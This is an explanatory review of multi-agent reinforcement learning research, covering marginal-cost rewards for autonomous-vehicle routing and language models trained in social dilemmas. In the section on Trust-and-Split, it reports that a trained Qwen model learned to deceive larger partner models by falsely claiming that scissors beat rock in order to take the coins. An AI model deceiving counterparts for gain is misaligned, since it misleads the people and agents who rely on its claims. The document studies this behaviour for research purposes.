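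Psarou (2026), in *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lists the seven algorithms tested. In three of them, each car learns on its own, using deep Q-learning, PPO or soft actor-critic. The other four, MAPPO, multi-agent soft actor-critic, VDN and QMIX, use shared information during training. VDN and QMIX combine the cars' action values into one value for the team.

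Once the traffic and departure times varied randomly, the cars failed to find the best solution even after long training. Learning cars on the street network of Ingolstadt, Germany, did not settle either, and travel times there kept fluctuating.

### A failure of learning, not of incentives

Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, examined the incentives in the two-road task. With the humans fixed on route 0, the ten learning cars have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible joint choices. For each one, the researchers checked whether any car could shorten its own trip by switching roads. In every joint choice except one, at least one car could. The exception has all ten cars on route 0, and it also gives the shortest total travel time. The cars therefore had no conflict of interest, and there was no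 worse equilibrium for them to settle into.

The earlier study reported two equilibria, but it counted the cases in which all 22 drivers may change roads. A small model with invented numbers shows how both findings can be right. Suppose route 1 always takes 60 seconds, and route 0 takes 50 seconds plus one second for every car on route 1, because of the wait at the junction.

If all 22 cars are on route 0, each trip takes 50 seconds, and a car that switches needs 60. If they are all on route 1, each trip takes 60 seconds, and a car that switches needs 71 because it has to give way to the 21 others. Both are equilibria, and the second is a coordination failure like the one in the stag hunt. But if 12 humans stay on route 0, at most 10 cars can be on route 1. A car that leaves route 1 then gives way to only 9 others and needs 59 seconds, so switching saves time and the worse equilibrium disappears.

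The same model suggests why ten cars learn much more slowly than one. For a car that learns alone, route 0 is faster by 10 seconds every day. If nine other cars are still choosing at random, 4.5 of them take route 1 on average. The advantage of route 0 then shrinks to an average of 5.5 seconds and changes from day to day.

The simulated traffic is noisier than this model. In one example from Psarou and colleagues, car 3 took route 0 while cars 1 and 5 took route 1. Car 3 would have arrived 21 seconds sooner without car 1, and 9.6 seconds sooner without car 5. Car 3 chose before car 5 departed, so it could not have observed car 5's route. A day like this makes route 0 look bad to car 3 even though it is the right choice in the long run.

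Missing information therefore makes learning harder, but it does not limit what the cars could achieve, since always taking route 0 requires no observations. MAPPO's central critic did not solve the problem either. Selfish cars trained with MAPPO still averaged 62.0 seconds per trip, about four seconds more than with the reward described next.

### Charging a car for the delay it causes

Psarou and colleagues proposed a *marginal-cost reward*, which charges each car for the delay that its presence causes to others. After each simulated day, the program runs the same day again without car $j$, keeping everyone else's route the same, and compares the travel times. Let $t_i(u)$ be car $i$'s travel time when the cars make the joint choice $u$, and $t_i(u^{-j})$ its travel time when car $j$ is absent. The delay caused by car $j$ and its reward are

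$$m_j = \sum_{i \neq j}\bigl[t_i(u) - t_i(u^{-j})\bigr], \qquad r_j = -t_j(u) - \beta\, m_j$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the charge. A positive $m_j$ means that car $j$ held others up, and this lowers its reward. The 2025 paper uses the same symbol for travel times and rewards, so its equation and its algorithm have opposite signs if $e$, the symbol in question, stands for travel time in both.

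PRIMAL's blocking penalty is a rough relative, but its size does not depend on the length of the delay.

The sum covers only the other learning cars in the "group" version of the reward, and all drivers in the "system" version. In the 2025 experiments, the program passed each delay through $\tanh$, which limits it to between −1 and 1. A delay of one second counts as 0.76, while delays of 3 seconds and 21 seconds both count as nearly 1. The sum is therefore closer to a count of delayed drivers than to a total of seconds.

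The weight in the main two-road experiments was 200. A car therefore lost about 200 points if it delayed one other driver by three seconds, more than three times what it lost for its own trip of around a minute. With these settings, the cars were mostly learning to avoid delaying others.

The table shows average travel times in seconds over the last 100 days, when the cars used their trained policies without exploring. UCB is a simple method that records the average reward of each road and gives a bonus to roads it has rarely tried. IDQN is independent deep Q-learning. The right-hand columns show results for the group version.

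| Algorithm | Learning cars, selfish | Humans, selfish | Learning cars, marginal cost | Humans, marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 | 65.1 | 57.9 | 51.7 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 | 64.4 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| IDQN | 64.1 | 70.3 | 56.8 | 50.9 |

With IDQN, the new reward shortened trips by 11% for the learning cars and by 28% for the humans. The twelve humans accounted for about three quarters of the total time saved. They stayed on route 0 throughout, so every learning car that wrongly took route 1 could make them wait at the junction.

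The system version gave similar results, and so did tests with random variation in the traffic. The group version could help the humans without counting them because a learning car on route 1 delays both humans and other learning cars.

The cars in these runs trained for only a few hundred days, so the comparison mainly measures how fast they learn. With the new reward, they came close to the best joint choice after as few as 100 days in some settings. One reason, seen in the small model, is that the new reward widens the difference in reward between the two roads. While the other nine learning cars choose at random, a car on route 1 loses 5.5 seconds and delays an average of 16.5 cars on route 0 by a second each. With $\beta = 1$ and no $\tanh$, counting those delays raises the difference from 5.5 to 22.

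Some of the improvement may come from the larger scale of the rewards. UCB's cars needed about 300 days to learn with a weight of 10 and fewer with 100 or 200, while MAPPO's cars learned no faster with 100 than with 10. Multiplying the selfish reward by a constant would be a useful control, because it would enlarge the difference in reward between the roads without adding information about other drivers.

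### Difference rewards, tolls and selfish routing

The idea of removing one agent and comparing the results is older than these experiments. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed it for groups of learning agents around 2000, and researchers now call the result a *difference reward*. If $G$ measures how well the whole group does, agent $j$ receives

$$D_j = G(u) - G(u^{-j})$$

For traffic, let $G$ be minus the total travel time of all cars. Separating car $j$'s own time from everyone else's gives

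$$D_j = -t_j(u) - \sum_{i\neq j}\bigl[t_i(u)-t_i(u^{-j})\bigr] = -t_j(u) - m_j$$

This is the marginal-cost reward with $\beta = 1$ and without the $\tanh$. The term $G(u^{-j})$ is the same whichever road car $j$ takes, because it is calculated without car $j$. So if only car $j$ switches roads, its reward changes by exactly as much as $G$ does. This makes the game a potential game with $G$ as its potential, and the reward includes the car's effect on others, which an ordinary independent learner's reward leaves out.

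A team reward of $G$ would give the same incentives, but subtracting $G(u^{-j})$ removes much of the variation that other drivers cause, which makes credit assignment easier. As Psarou and colleagues recount, Tumer and Agogino applied difference rewards to traffic in 2006 and found that these rewards could benefit both the agents and the system. In 2014, Grunitzki and colleagues compared difference rewards with selfish rewards for route choice and found that difference rewards gave shorter average travel times.

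Economists reached a similar solution with road tolls. Under *marginal-cost pricing*, each driver pays for the extra delay they cause others. The toll makes drivers take account of this delay, which they would otherwise ignore, as the charge in the reward does for learning cars. A toll costs a person money, so its effect depends on how that person values time, whereas the charge is only a number used in training.

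In many road networks, selfish choices are inefficient even after everyone has learned perfectly. Tolls address this problem, which the two-road task does not have. In a version of an example associated with the economist Arthur Pigou, ten cars choose between a wide road that always takes 10.5 minutes and a narrow road that takes as many minutes as there are cars on it.

Every car prefers the narrow road, since it takes at most 10 minutes. In equilibrium all ten cars use it, and their trips add up to 100 minutes. If five cars used each road, the total would be

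$$5\times 5 + 5\times 10.5 = 77.5$$

and no other split does better. But a selfish car on the wide road would switch back, because it could cut its own trip from 10.5 minutes to 6.

A car that shares the narrow road with $n-1$ others delays each of them by one minute. Under a marginal-cost reward, it therefore loses $n + \beta(n-1)$ by taking that road and 10.5 by taking the wide one. The table shows where the cars end up for different values of the weight $\beta$.

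| Weight β | Cars on the narrow road | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 77.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 88 |

At the full charge, selfish learners would settle on the best split. A very small charge changes nothing. This fits a result from Sharon and colleagues (2019), which Psarou and colleagues cite, that tolls set too low can leave traffic as slow as it would be without them. A charge well above the actual delay leaves the narrow road underused.

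The best split is also unequal. Five cars take 5 minutes and the other five take 10.5, half a minute more than in the selfish equilibrium. If the cars took turns on the faster road from day to day, each would average 7.75 minutes.

### When the charge leaves the equilibrium alone

Psarou and colleagues argue that their reward speeds up learning without changing the game's equilibria. If the reward did change them, they note, the improvement might only mean that the cars were solving a different problem. In the two-road task, they searched for equilibria with weights up to 100 and always found the same one, in which all cars take route 0.

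Their argument begins with the fact that $t_i(u^{-j})$ does not depend on car $j$'s route. Leaving aside the $\tanh$, a switch of roads therefore changes the amount that car $j$ loses by

$$\delta_j + \beta\,\Delta C_j$$

where $\delta_j$ is the change in its own travel time and $\Delta C_j$ is the change in everyone else's total. If both have the same sign, the charge can never reverse the car's preference, however large $\beta$ is. Psarou and colleagues call this assumption *aligned externality*.

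The small model of the two-road task satisfies the assumption. With everyone on route 0, a car that moves to route 1 lengthens its own trip by 10 seconds and delays the 21 other cars by a second each. The example with the narrow road does not. When all ten cars are on it, a car that moves to the wide road loses half a minute but saves the others nine minutes in total. The selfish equilibrium then survives only as long as

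$$\beta < \frac{0.5}{9} \approx 0.056$$

Above that, the equilibrium changes, as it should. So whether the reward preserves the equilibria depends on the road network. It does when selfish and group interests already lead to the same solution, but Psarou and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are rare.

The $\tanh$ creates a separate problem because the proof treats the comparison without car $j$ as a constant that cancels out, and it no longer cancels once each delay has passed through a curved function. Suppose one road would delay a single driver by 20 seconds and another would delay three drivers by one second each. The total delays are 20 and 3 seconds, but after the $\tanh$ they count as 1.0 and 2.3, so a car with a large enough weight on the charge would choose the road that causes more delay. This doesn't affect the search through the 1,024 joint choices, but the argument is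 harder to extend to other networks than the paper suggests.

### A much smaller gain in Saint-Arnoult

In a test on the street network of Saint-Arnoult, a small French town, the selfish equilibrium differs from the best outcome for the group. The network has 1,289 junctions and other nodes. Each of 111 drivers chose among three routes, and ten of the drivers were learning cars that trained with UCB for 300 days. The charge had a weight of 0.3.

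| Reward | Ten learning cars, total seconds | All drivers, total seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1,855.1 | 27,493.9 |
| Marginal cost, group version | 1,851.3 | 27,494.8 |
| Marginal cost, system version | 1,847.9 | 27,488.8 |

With the system version, the learning cars saved 0.4% of their travel time. All drivers together saved about 5 seconds out of 27,494, or 0.02%. This is too small to count as an improvement for the town, because the total for the selfish version had a standard deviation of 15.6 seconds. The group version made the total very slightly longer.

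Six of the ten cars had shorter trips with the system version, one by only 0.03 seconds, and the other four had shorter trips with the group version. One car, which saved 7.1 seconds on a trip of almost seven minutes, accounts for most of the group's gain under the system version.

The small effect is unsurprising, because ten of the 111 cars have little influence on congestion and 300 days is a short training period in a network with so many possible joint choices. But the experiment does not support large claims about how well the reward would work in real towns. In the two-road task, the reward succeeded by helping cars find a solution that already suited each of them.

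### Hundreds of learning cars

*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) reports longer tests with many more cars. The simulations had 1,035 drivers in Ingolstadt and 523 in the French town of Provins, each with four possible routes. After 300 days with human drivers only, some drivers switched to learning cars. Each car then trained separately for 10,000 days with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method. The reward used the full delays, without the $\tanh$.

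The next table shows how much shorter trips in Ingolstadt were after the switch than before it, with 40% learning cars. A negative number means longer trips. The figures are averages over three runs, with a weight of 0.1 wherever there is a charge.

| Who receives the charge | Humans | Learning cars | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (selfish cars) | −1.66% | +3.74% | +0.50% |
| All learning cars | −1.06% | +3.79% | +0.88% |
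| The 40% with the most impact | −1.25% | +3.78% | +0.76% |
| The 10% with the most impact | −1.50% | +3.78% | +0.61% |

Selfish learning cars shortened their own trips partly at the humans' expense, though total travel time still fell a little. The charge removed about a third of the harm to humans. Psarou and colleagues report that the learning cars also benefited, but their gain of 0.05 percentage points is much smaller than the standard deviation between runs, about 0.7 points. It is safer to conclude that the charge left them no worse off on average.

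A larger weight did not work well. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the harm to humans by only another 0.1 points, while the learning cars did 1.3 points worse and all drivers together did 0.5 points worse. In Provins, the total for all drivers also got worse when the weight was too high.

This differs from the overcharging in the example with the narrow road, where the harm began only above a weight of 1. For weights between 0 and 1, the reward is a mixture of the selfish reward and the difference reward, since

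$$-t_j - \beta m_j = (1-\beta)(-t_j) + \beta D_j$$

More weight should therefore bring each car's interest closer to that of the whole system. The results were probably poor because the charge becomes too noisy to learn from. It adds up the changes in the travel times of more than a thousand other drivers, and removing one car from a busy network can change many of those times for reasons that have little to do with how good its route was. The cars would then fail to learn the behaviour that the reward favours, even though the reward was reasonable.

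### The cost of running each day again

The program needs one extra simulation per learning car per day. This was manageable in the two-road task because there were only 1,024 joint choices. If the cars tried all of them, the program would need 10,240 extra runs, and it could reuse the results whenever the same joint choice came up.

In Ingolstadt, about 414 learning cars trained for 10,000 days, which required 4.14 million extra simulations. The simulations are independent, so many can run at the same time, but this does not reduce the total computation. Psarou names the amount of computation as a key limitation.

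To reduce the number of extra simulations, Psarou and colleagues calculated the charge only for the cars whose routes seemed to matter most. They simulated 800,000 different joint choices and worked out the average total travel time for each route a car could take. A car received a high impact score if this average varied a lot between its routes. Charging only the 40% of cars with the highest scores preserved about 68% of the benefit to humans and reduced the extra simulations to about 2.46 million, including those needed for the scores.

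When only some cars were charged, they fared worse than the selfish ones. When the researchers charged only the top 10%, those cars' trips became 0.18% longer than before the switch, while the selfish learning cars' trips became 4.21% shorter. Part of this gap may reflect which cars had high scores. When the researchers charged a random 10% instead, the charged cars' trips became 3.45% shorter and the selfish cars' trips 3.78% shorter.

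A car owner could therefore have reason to prefer the selfish reward, even if the learning cars do about as well when they all have the charge. That would resemble a social dilemma between owners, but the differences in the random test are smaller than the variation between runs.

The method depends on a good model of traffic and of how people choose routes, because nobody can repeat a day outside a simulator with one car missing. In *Position*, a 2026 version of the first study, Psarou, Akman and colleagues say that no accurate models of human route choice exist. They also warn that training on real streets could disrupt traffic, and that human drivers would adapt to the cars in unpredictable ways. They call on city authorities to monitor and evaluate the routing algorithms that car companies propose.

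### Why an average is a weak signal

A simpler way to make a car take others into account is to add their average travel time to its reward, which needs no extra simulations. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, using a simulation of Csömör, a small town in Hungary, with 1,200 drivers and three routes for each trip.

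After 1,000 days, learning cars replaced 377 of the drivers, each car with its own deep Q-learning network. For the next 3,000 days, only the cars learned, and then humans and cars both adapted for another 2,000. The researchers compared six rewards, giving all learning cars in a run the same one. As before, positive numbers mean shorter trips.

| Reward: what the car minimises | Learning cars | Humans | All drivers |
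|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: its own time | +4.57% | −0.70% | +0.96% |
| Social: half its own time, half everyone's average | +4.21% | −0.66% | +0.87% |
| Collaborative: half its own time, half the learning cars' average | +4.28% | −0.71% | +0.86% |
| Competitive: twice its own time, minus the humans' average | +4.59% | −0.75% | +0.93% |
| Altruistic: everyone's average | −23.06% | +0.27% | −7.06% |
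| Malicious: minus the humans' average | −36.29% | −5.43% | −15.12% |

The social cars behaved almost exactly like the selfish ones, partly because the social reward averaged over so many drivers. The program included everyone who started within five minutes of the car, about 200 people if departures are spread evenly over the hour. If a car delays others by a total of one minute, the average rises by 0.3 seconds, and half of that, 0.15 seconds, enters the reward. A minute added to the car's own trip counts for 30 seconds. In the terms used above, this corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.005, so the social reward is nearly the same as the selfish one.

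The altruistic cars' goal should have reduced everyone's travel time, yet total travel time rose by 7%. Their reward depended on average travel time, with no separate term for their own trips. Choosing a route one minute longer would change a car's reward by only about 0.3 seconds, while the choices of hundreds of other drivers also moved the average up and down. Akman and colleagues observed that the altruistic cars' rewards improved the least steadily, which suggests that the cars had trouble learning from this signal.

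The marginal-cost reward avoids this problem by using the total delay instead of an average and subtracting what the total would have been without the car. In Csömör, altruistic cars made traffic far worse than selfish cars did because they could not learn from their reward. This result therefore points to a failure of credit assignment more than a flaw in unselfish rewards.

Learning cars may also lose some of their advantage as their share of traffic grows. In a simulation of Manhattan by Akman and colleagues, learning cars had shorter trips than human drivers under every reward tested, but the advantage was smaller when learning cars made up 20% of traffic than when they made up 12.5%.

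### Standard algorithms on real street networks

*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing learning algorithms on real street networks. The Saint-Arnoult and Provins experiments took their maps from it. In the benchmark's tests, the algorithms rarely outperformed human drivers.

This fits the two-road experiments, in which cars failed to learn a choice that would have benefited each of them. A better reward can make such a choice easier to find, but the results from Ingolstadt suggest that hundreds of cars may still be unable to learn reliably from that reward.

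## Language models trained in social dilemmas

An agent in a social dilemma can learn perfectly and still act selfishly, because its own reward favours selfishness. Researchers first studied this in small neural networks and now study it in language models that negotiate.

### Gathering and hunting

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied social dilemmas in a grid world rather than a payoff table. In its game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits temporarily remove the other agent from the game. Hitting a rival earns no reward, but it leaves all the apples to the remaining agent. Each agent trained its own network independently by deep Q-learning.

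After 40 million training steps, agents fired at each other often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, an agent gains nothing by removing its rival.

Leibo and colleagues then paired peaceful policies, trained where apples were plentiful, with aggressive ones, trained where apples were scarce. They put the average returns in a two-by-two table. Most of the tables that counted as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. They call a game that produces a social dilemma in this way a *sequential social dilemma*, because cooperating or *defecting* (acting selfishly) describes a whole policy rather than a single move. Their definition is broader than the one used earlier because it also covers stag hunts.

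In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are close by when one of them catches it. Larger networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. A more capable learner can therefore become more or less selfish, depending on whether selfish or cooperative behaviour takes more skill.

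### Three games for language models

Language models start from human text and from training that encourages helpfulness, so they might resist the pull towards selfishness. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this with three games for two players, each lasting ten rounds:

- *Iterated prisoner's dilemma.* The payoffs are those of the earlier table: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. The instructions call the actions A and B and never name the game, so a model cannot simply recall the textbook answer.
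- *Split No-Comm.* The players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players know all the values. They ask for quantities at the same time, and if they ask for more than there is, each receives a share in proportion to its request.
- *Trust-and-Split.* The players divide ten coins, which are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and the winning hand gets the higher value. The players exchange one message each before they make their requests, and both hands become public after the round.

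The rules of Trust-and-Split make it a prisoner's dilemma. If both players always ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 in a good round and 5 in a bad one, or 27.5 on average. If the coins always go to the player who values them more, each averages 50. A greedy player facing an honest cooperator gets 100 in its good rounds and 5 in its bad ones, an average of 52.5, while the cooperator averages 25. Compared with mutual cooperation, a player gains only 2.5 per round by being greedy against a cooperator, and each player loses 22.5 per round when both are greedy.

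### What ordinary reinforcement learning did

The baseline was a version of *GRPO*, a policy gradient method widely used for language models. It compares several games with the same starting conditions and reinforces the choices made in the better ones, much as DMM's final training stage does. Each model played against itself, and each player learned from its own reward. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 4 to 8 billion weights.

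Every model ended up at the greedy level in every game:

| Game | Both cooperate fully | Both greedy, where training ended |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models began above the greedy level and lost reward as they trained. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly rose above the greedy level and then fell back. The Llama and Gemma models started below it and climbed, so their reward curves would look like progress. In Trust-and-Split, the trained players told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

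Training against a partner whose weights were fixed also produced deception. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model. After about 50 updates, the smaller model began to earn more than its partner. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano had the same result. Both partners date from 2025 and ran with low reasoning effort, so newer models may be harder to fool.

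### Why repetition is not enough

A player that meets the same partner again can retaliate. The best-known way to do so is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the total payoffs are:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays tit-for-tat** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
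| **Agent always defects** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

With only these two strategies to choose from, the repeated game is a stag hunt. Tit-for-tat pays more than constant defection as soon as the partner plays it with a probability above 1/17, or about 6%. (A player that knows which round is the last can do slightly better by defecting in that round, for a total of 32. Piche and colleagues found no difference between games of fixed and random length.)

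Independent learners fail to reach mutual cooperation because both start untrained. An untrained partner retaliates weakly, if at all, and defecting always earns more reward against a partner that doesn't react. Both agents therefore drift towards defection before either has learned to retaliate strongly enough to deter it. They end up selfish partly because each round rewards defection and partly because they fail to coordinate on reciprocity.

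### Shaping what the partner learns

*LOLA* (Foerster et al., 2018) addressed this by dropping the assumption that the partner's policy stays fixed. Each agent's update includes a model of how the partner will learn from the agent's behaviour. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. But the computation grows with the square of the number of weights, which rules it out for language models.

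*Advantage Alignment*, which Duque and colleagues developed for small networks and Piche and colleagues adapted, gets a similar effect more cheaply. It rests on the *advantage*, which is how much better a return is than expected. Let $A^1_t$ be the agent's own advantage in round $t$ and $A^2_t$ its partner's. Where an ordinary policy gradient uses $A^1_t$, Advantage Alignment uses

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

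The reasoning behind the added term runs as follows:

1. The partner tends to choose actions that have brought it higher returns. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly.
2. The return on the partner's earlier moves depends partly on how the agent responds to them later.
3. If those earlier moves were good for the agent, the agent should respond in a way that benefits the partner, so that the partner makes them more often.
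4. If they were bad for the agent, it should respond in a way that hurts the partner, so that the partner makes them less often.

The sum measures how well earlier rounds went for the agent, with recent ones counting most. Take the settings for the prisoner's dilemma, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose that cooperating in round 3 has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +2 for its partner. If the agent's advantage was +1 in both earlier rounds, the sum is $0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$ and the total is

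$$-0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 2 \times 1.71 \approx 1.04$$

The update then makes cooperating more likely, even though cooperating by itself lowers the agent's reward. If the agent's advantage was −1 in both earlier rounds, the total is about −2.04, and the update makes cooperating less likely.

Under Advantage Alignment, a partner's gains count in the agent's favour if the partner has treated it well, and against it if the partner has treated it badly. A reward for kindness would instead make the agent value those gains whatever the partner had done, just as a marginal-cost reward penalizes a car for delaying even the worst drivers. Advantage Alignment leaves the agent's own payoffs in the game unchanged, and only the training program needs both players' rewards.

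### How well it worked

Piche and colleagues trained eight copies of Qwen-2.5-7B this way for each game. On average, the model played against an earlier version of itself in half of the training games. The table shows average rewards per round. Where there are two numbers, the second is the greedy opponent's reward.

| Policy | Split No-Comm, with itself | Split No-Comm, against greedy | Trust-and-Split, with itself | Trust-and-Split, against greedy |
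|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 82.5 | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Always cooperative | 127.5 | 68.3, 141.7 | 49.9 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 109.8 | 82.0, 86.5 | 41.6 | 26.2, 30.0 |

In Trust-and-Split, ordinary reinforcement learning on the sum of both players' rewards produced a cooperative policy. This policy did almost perfectly when paired with itself, but a greedy opponent earned nearly three times as much as it did. Models trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the joint reward but lost little to greedy opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with each other and defected against a partner that always defected, losing only the first round.

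These models did not play especially generously. Against a partner that always cooperated in Split No-Comm, they earned 134 while the partner earned 102.7. But when Piche and colleagues trained a new model against a frozen one, as they had done with GPT-OSS-120B, the new model failed to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

Without the added term, training ended close to the greedy level in all three games, with rewards of 1.0, 83.5 and 29.0. The old opponents were essential in Split No-Comm, where the average fell to 82.7 without them. In Trust-and-Split, comparing games with the same starting conditions mattered most, because chance otherwise outweighed the effect of the players' choices.

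The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, which accounts for much of the gap to full cooperation. The method has worked only with Qwen-2.5 models. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, another model with 7 billion parameters, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. If the weight $\beta$ is too large, an agent can increase the added term by doing badly itself, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number.

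### Agents that pay each other

Another approach changes the payoffs through transfers between agents. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) point out that many such schemes use transfers of a fixed size. In one of them, MATE, a transfer of 1 is just enough for a prisoner's dilemma in which an exploited agent receives 1 less than it would under mutual defection. If all rewards triple, the transfer must triple too, even though the dilemma is otherwise the same.

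Their own system, DRIVE, calculates the payment from the rewards. After each step:

1. An agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its reward $u_i$ to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour $j$ replies with $\Delta = \bar u_j - u_i$, where $\bar u_j$ is its own average reward in the current round of training.
3. The agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts the lowest reply that it sent.

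Suppose one agent repeatedly exploits another in the prisoner's dilemma and gets 5 while its victim averages 0. The reply is −5, which transfers 5 from the exploiter to the victim, leaving the exploiter with 0 and the victim with 5. This removes the dilemma, because an agent now gets more by cooperating than by defecting, whether the other agent cooperates (3 instead of 0) or defects (5 instead of 1).

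The swap is complete only if the exploitation is systematic. The formula always gives a lone exploiter its victim's average, so an agent that defects once against a partner averaging 3 still gets 3, and neither gains nor loses by defecting.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE on the iterated prisoner's dilemma and on grid games with up to 12 agents, with 20 runs each. With constant rewards, MATE did about as well as DRIVE in the grid games. Rescaling the rewards during training made MATE's agents cooperate much less in nearly every test, while DRIVE's mostly kept cooperating. DRIVE briefly did worse when the rewards came close to zero, because there was then hardly any difference between the payoffs to learn from.

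DRIVE depends on honest reports, because an agent that sends a false reply can unfairly penalise a neighbour and raise its own reward. Altmann and colleagues did not test language models, but the Qwen model that lied about rock, paper and scissors suggests that this weakness would matter for them.

### Contracts, mediators and reputation

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the rules of the game rather than the models. They told six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to maximise their own points and had them play four social dilemmas against every combination of opponents. Without added rules, the newer models nearly always defected. Only the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most games.

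The researchers then added one mechanism at a time:

- *Repetition.* The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
- *Reputation.* Players change partners every round but see each new partner's recent history. A fuller version also shows the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
- *Mediation.* Players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public.
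- *Contracts.* Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

When the models can use a mediator or a contract, each model proposes one, and a vote picks among the proposals. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and its partner gets 0. A simple contract would have a lone defector pay its partner 2. The defector then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. The payment equals the harm done, as with a marginal-cost reward, but the players agree to it themselves. A mediator can achieve much the same by cooperating for both players if both delegate to it, and defecting for any player that delegates alone.

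In the next table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models with higher payoffs become more common over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | Average over all opponents | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | not tested |
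| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed what little cooperation there was, but when a mechanism made cooperating beneficial, selection favoured the models that cooperated. The models themselves were fixed, however, and Tewolde and colleagues did not test whether models would learn to cooperate if trained with these mechanisms.

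They also proved that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support full cooperation in equilibrium, as long as further rounds are likely enough in the mechanisms that have them. The large differences therefore come from how the models played. With reputation, the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under every mechanism, so none of them guarantees cooperation. Unlike repetition, contracts and mediation also need someone to enforce them.

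### Cooperation that exploration destroyed

Even when repetition makes cooperation worthwhile, the learning process can destroy it. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 900 agents on a grid, each of which repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents share one small Q-network, and each observes only its own last action and those of its neighbours.

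The agents cooperated at a high rate when they explored little during training. Cooperation fell steadily as exploration increased, although the payoffs stayed the same. It fell similarly on larger grids and, according to the researchers, with other learning rates and optimisers.

They argue that this happens because the same observation can mean different things. Four cooperating neighbours may be part of a stable cooperative area, or they may be exploring at random in an area where everyone defects. Since all agents train the same network, it has to learn one response to both situations, and defection spreads. To test this, the researchers added the current level of exploration and the progress of training to each agent's input. Cooperation then no longer fell as exploration increased, which is good evidence that missing information was part of the cause.

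The role of the shared network is less clear. The researchers report that the collapse disappears when agents do not share a network, but their main comparison splits the agents into ten groups of 90, with one network per group. Cooperation in these groups partly recovered at high levels of exploration but was much lower overall than among agents that all shared a single network.

The researchers also describe full cooperation as a stable equilibrium that is better for everyone. They are right that it is better for everyone, but defecting earns a higher reward in any single round, so cooperation can be stable only if neighbours respond to defection in later rounds. The main text does not show that they did. The estimated values of the two actions also moved closer together as exploration increased. If the values were equal, the agents would choose each action half the time, so part of the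 collapse may be due to indifference and not a learned preference for defecting.

### Penalties, demonstrations and varied training

The fixes that helped robots in corridors may be less suited to social dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of more than 2 for each defection would make cooperating the better choice in every round. But the agent would then cooperate with anyone, and greedy opponents would probably exploit it as they did the model trained on the sum of rewards. To avoid this, the penalty would have to exempt defections made in retaliation. In Trust-and-Split, it would also have to depend on the players' hands, which determine whether asking for all ten coins is greedy or efficient. These are inferences from the payoffs, not experimental results.

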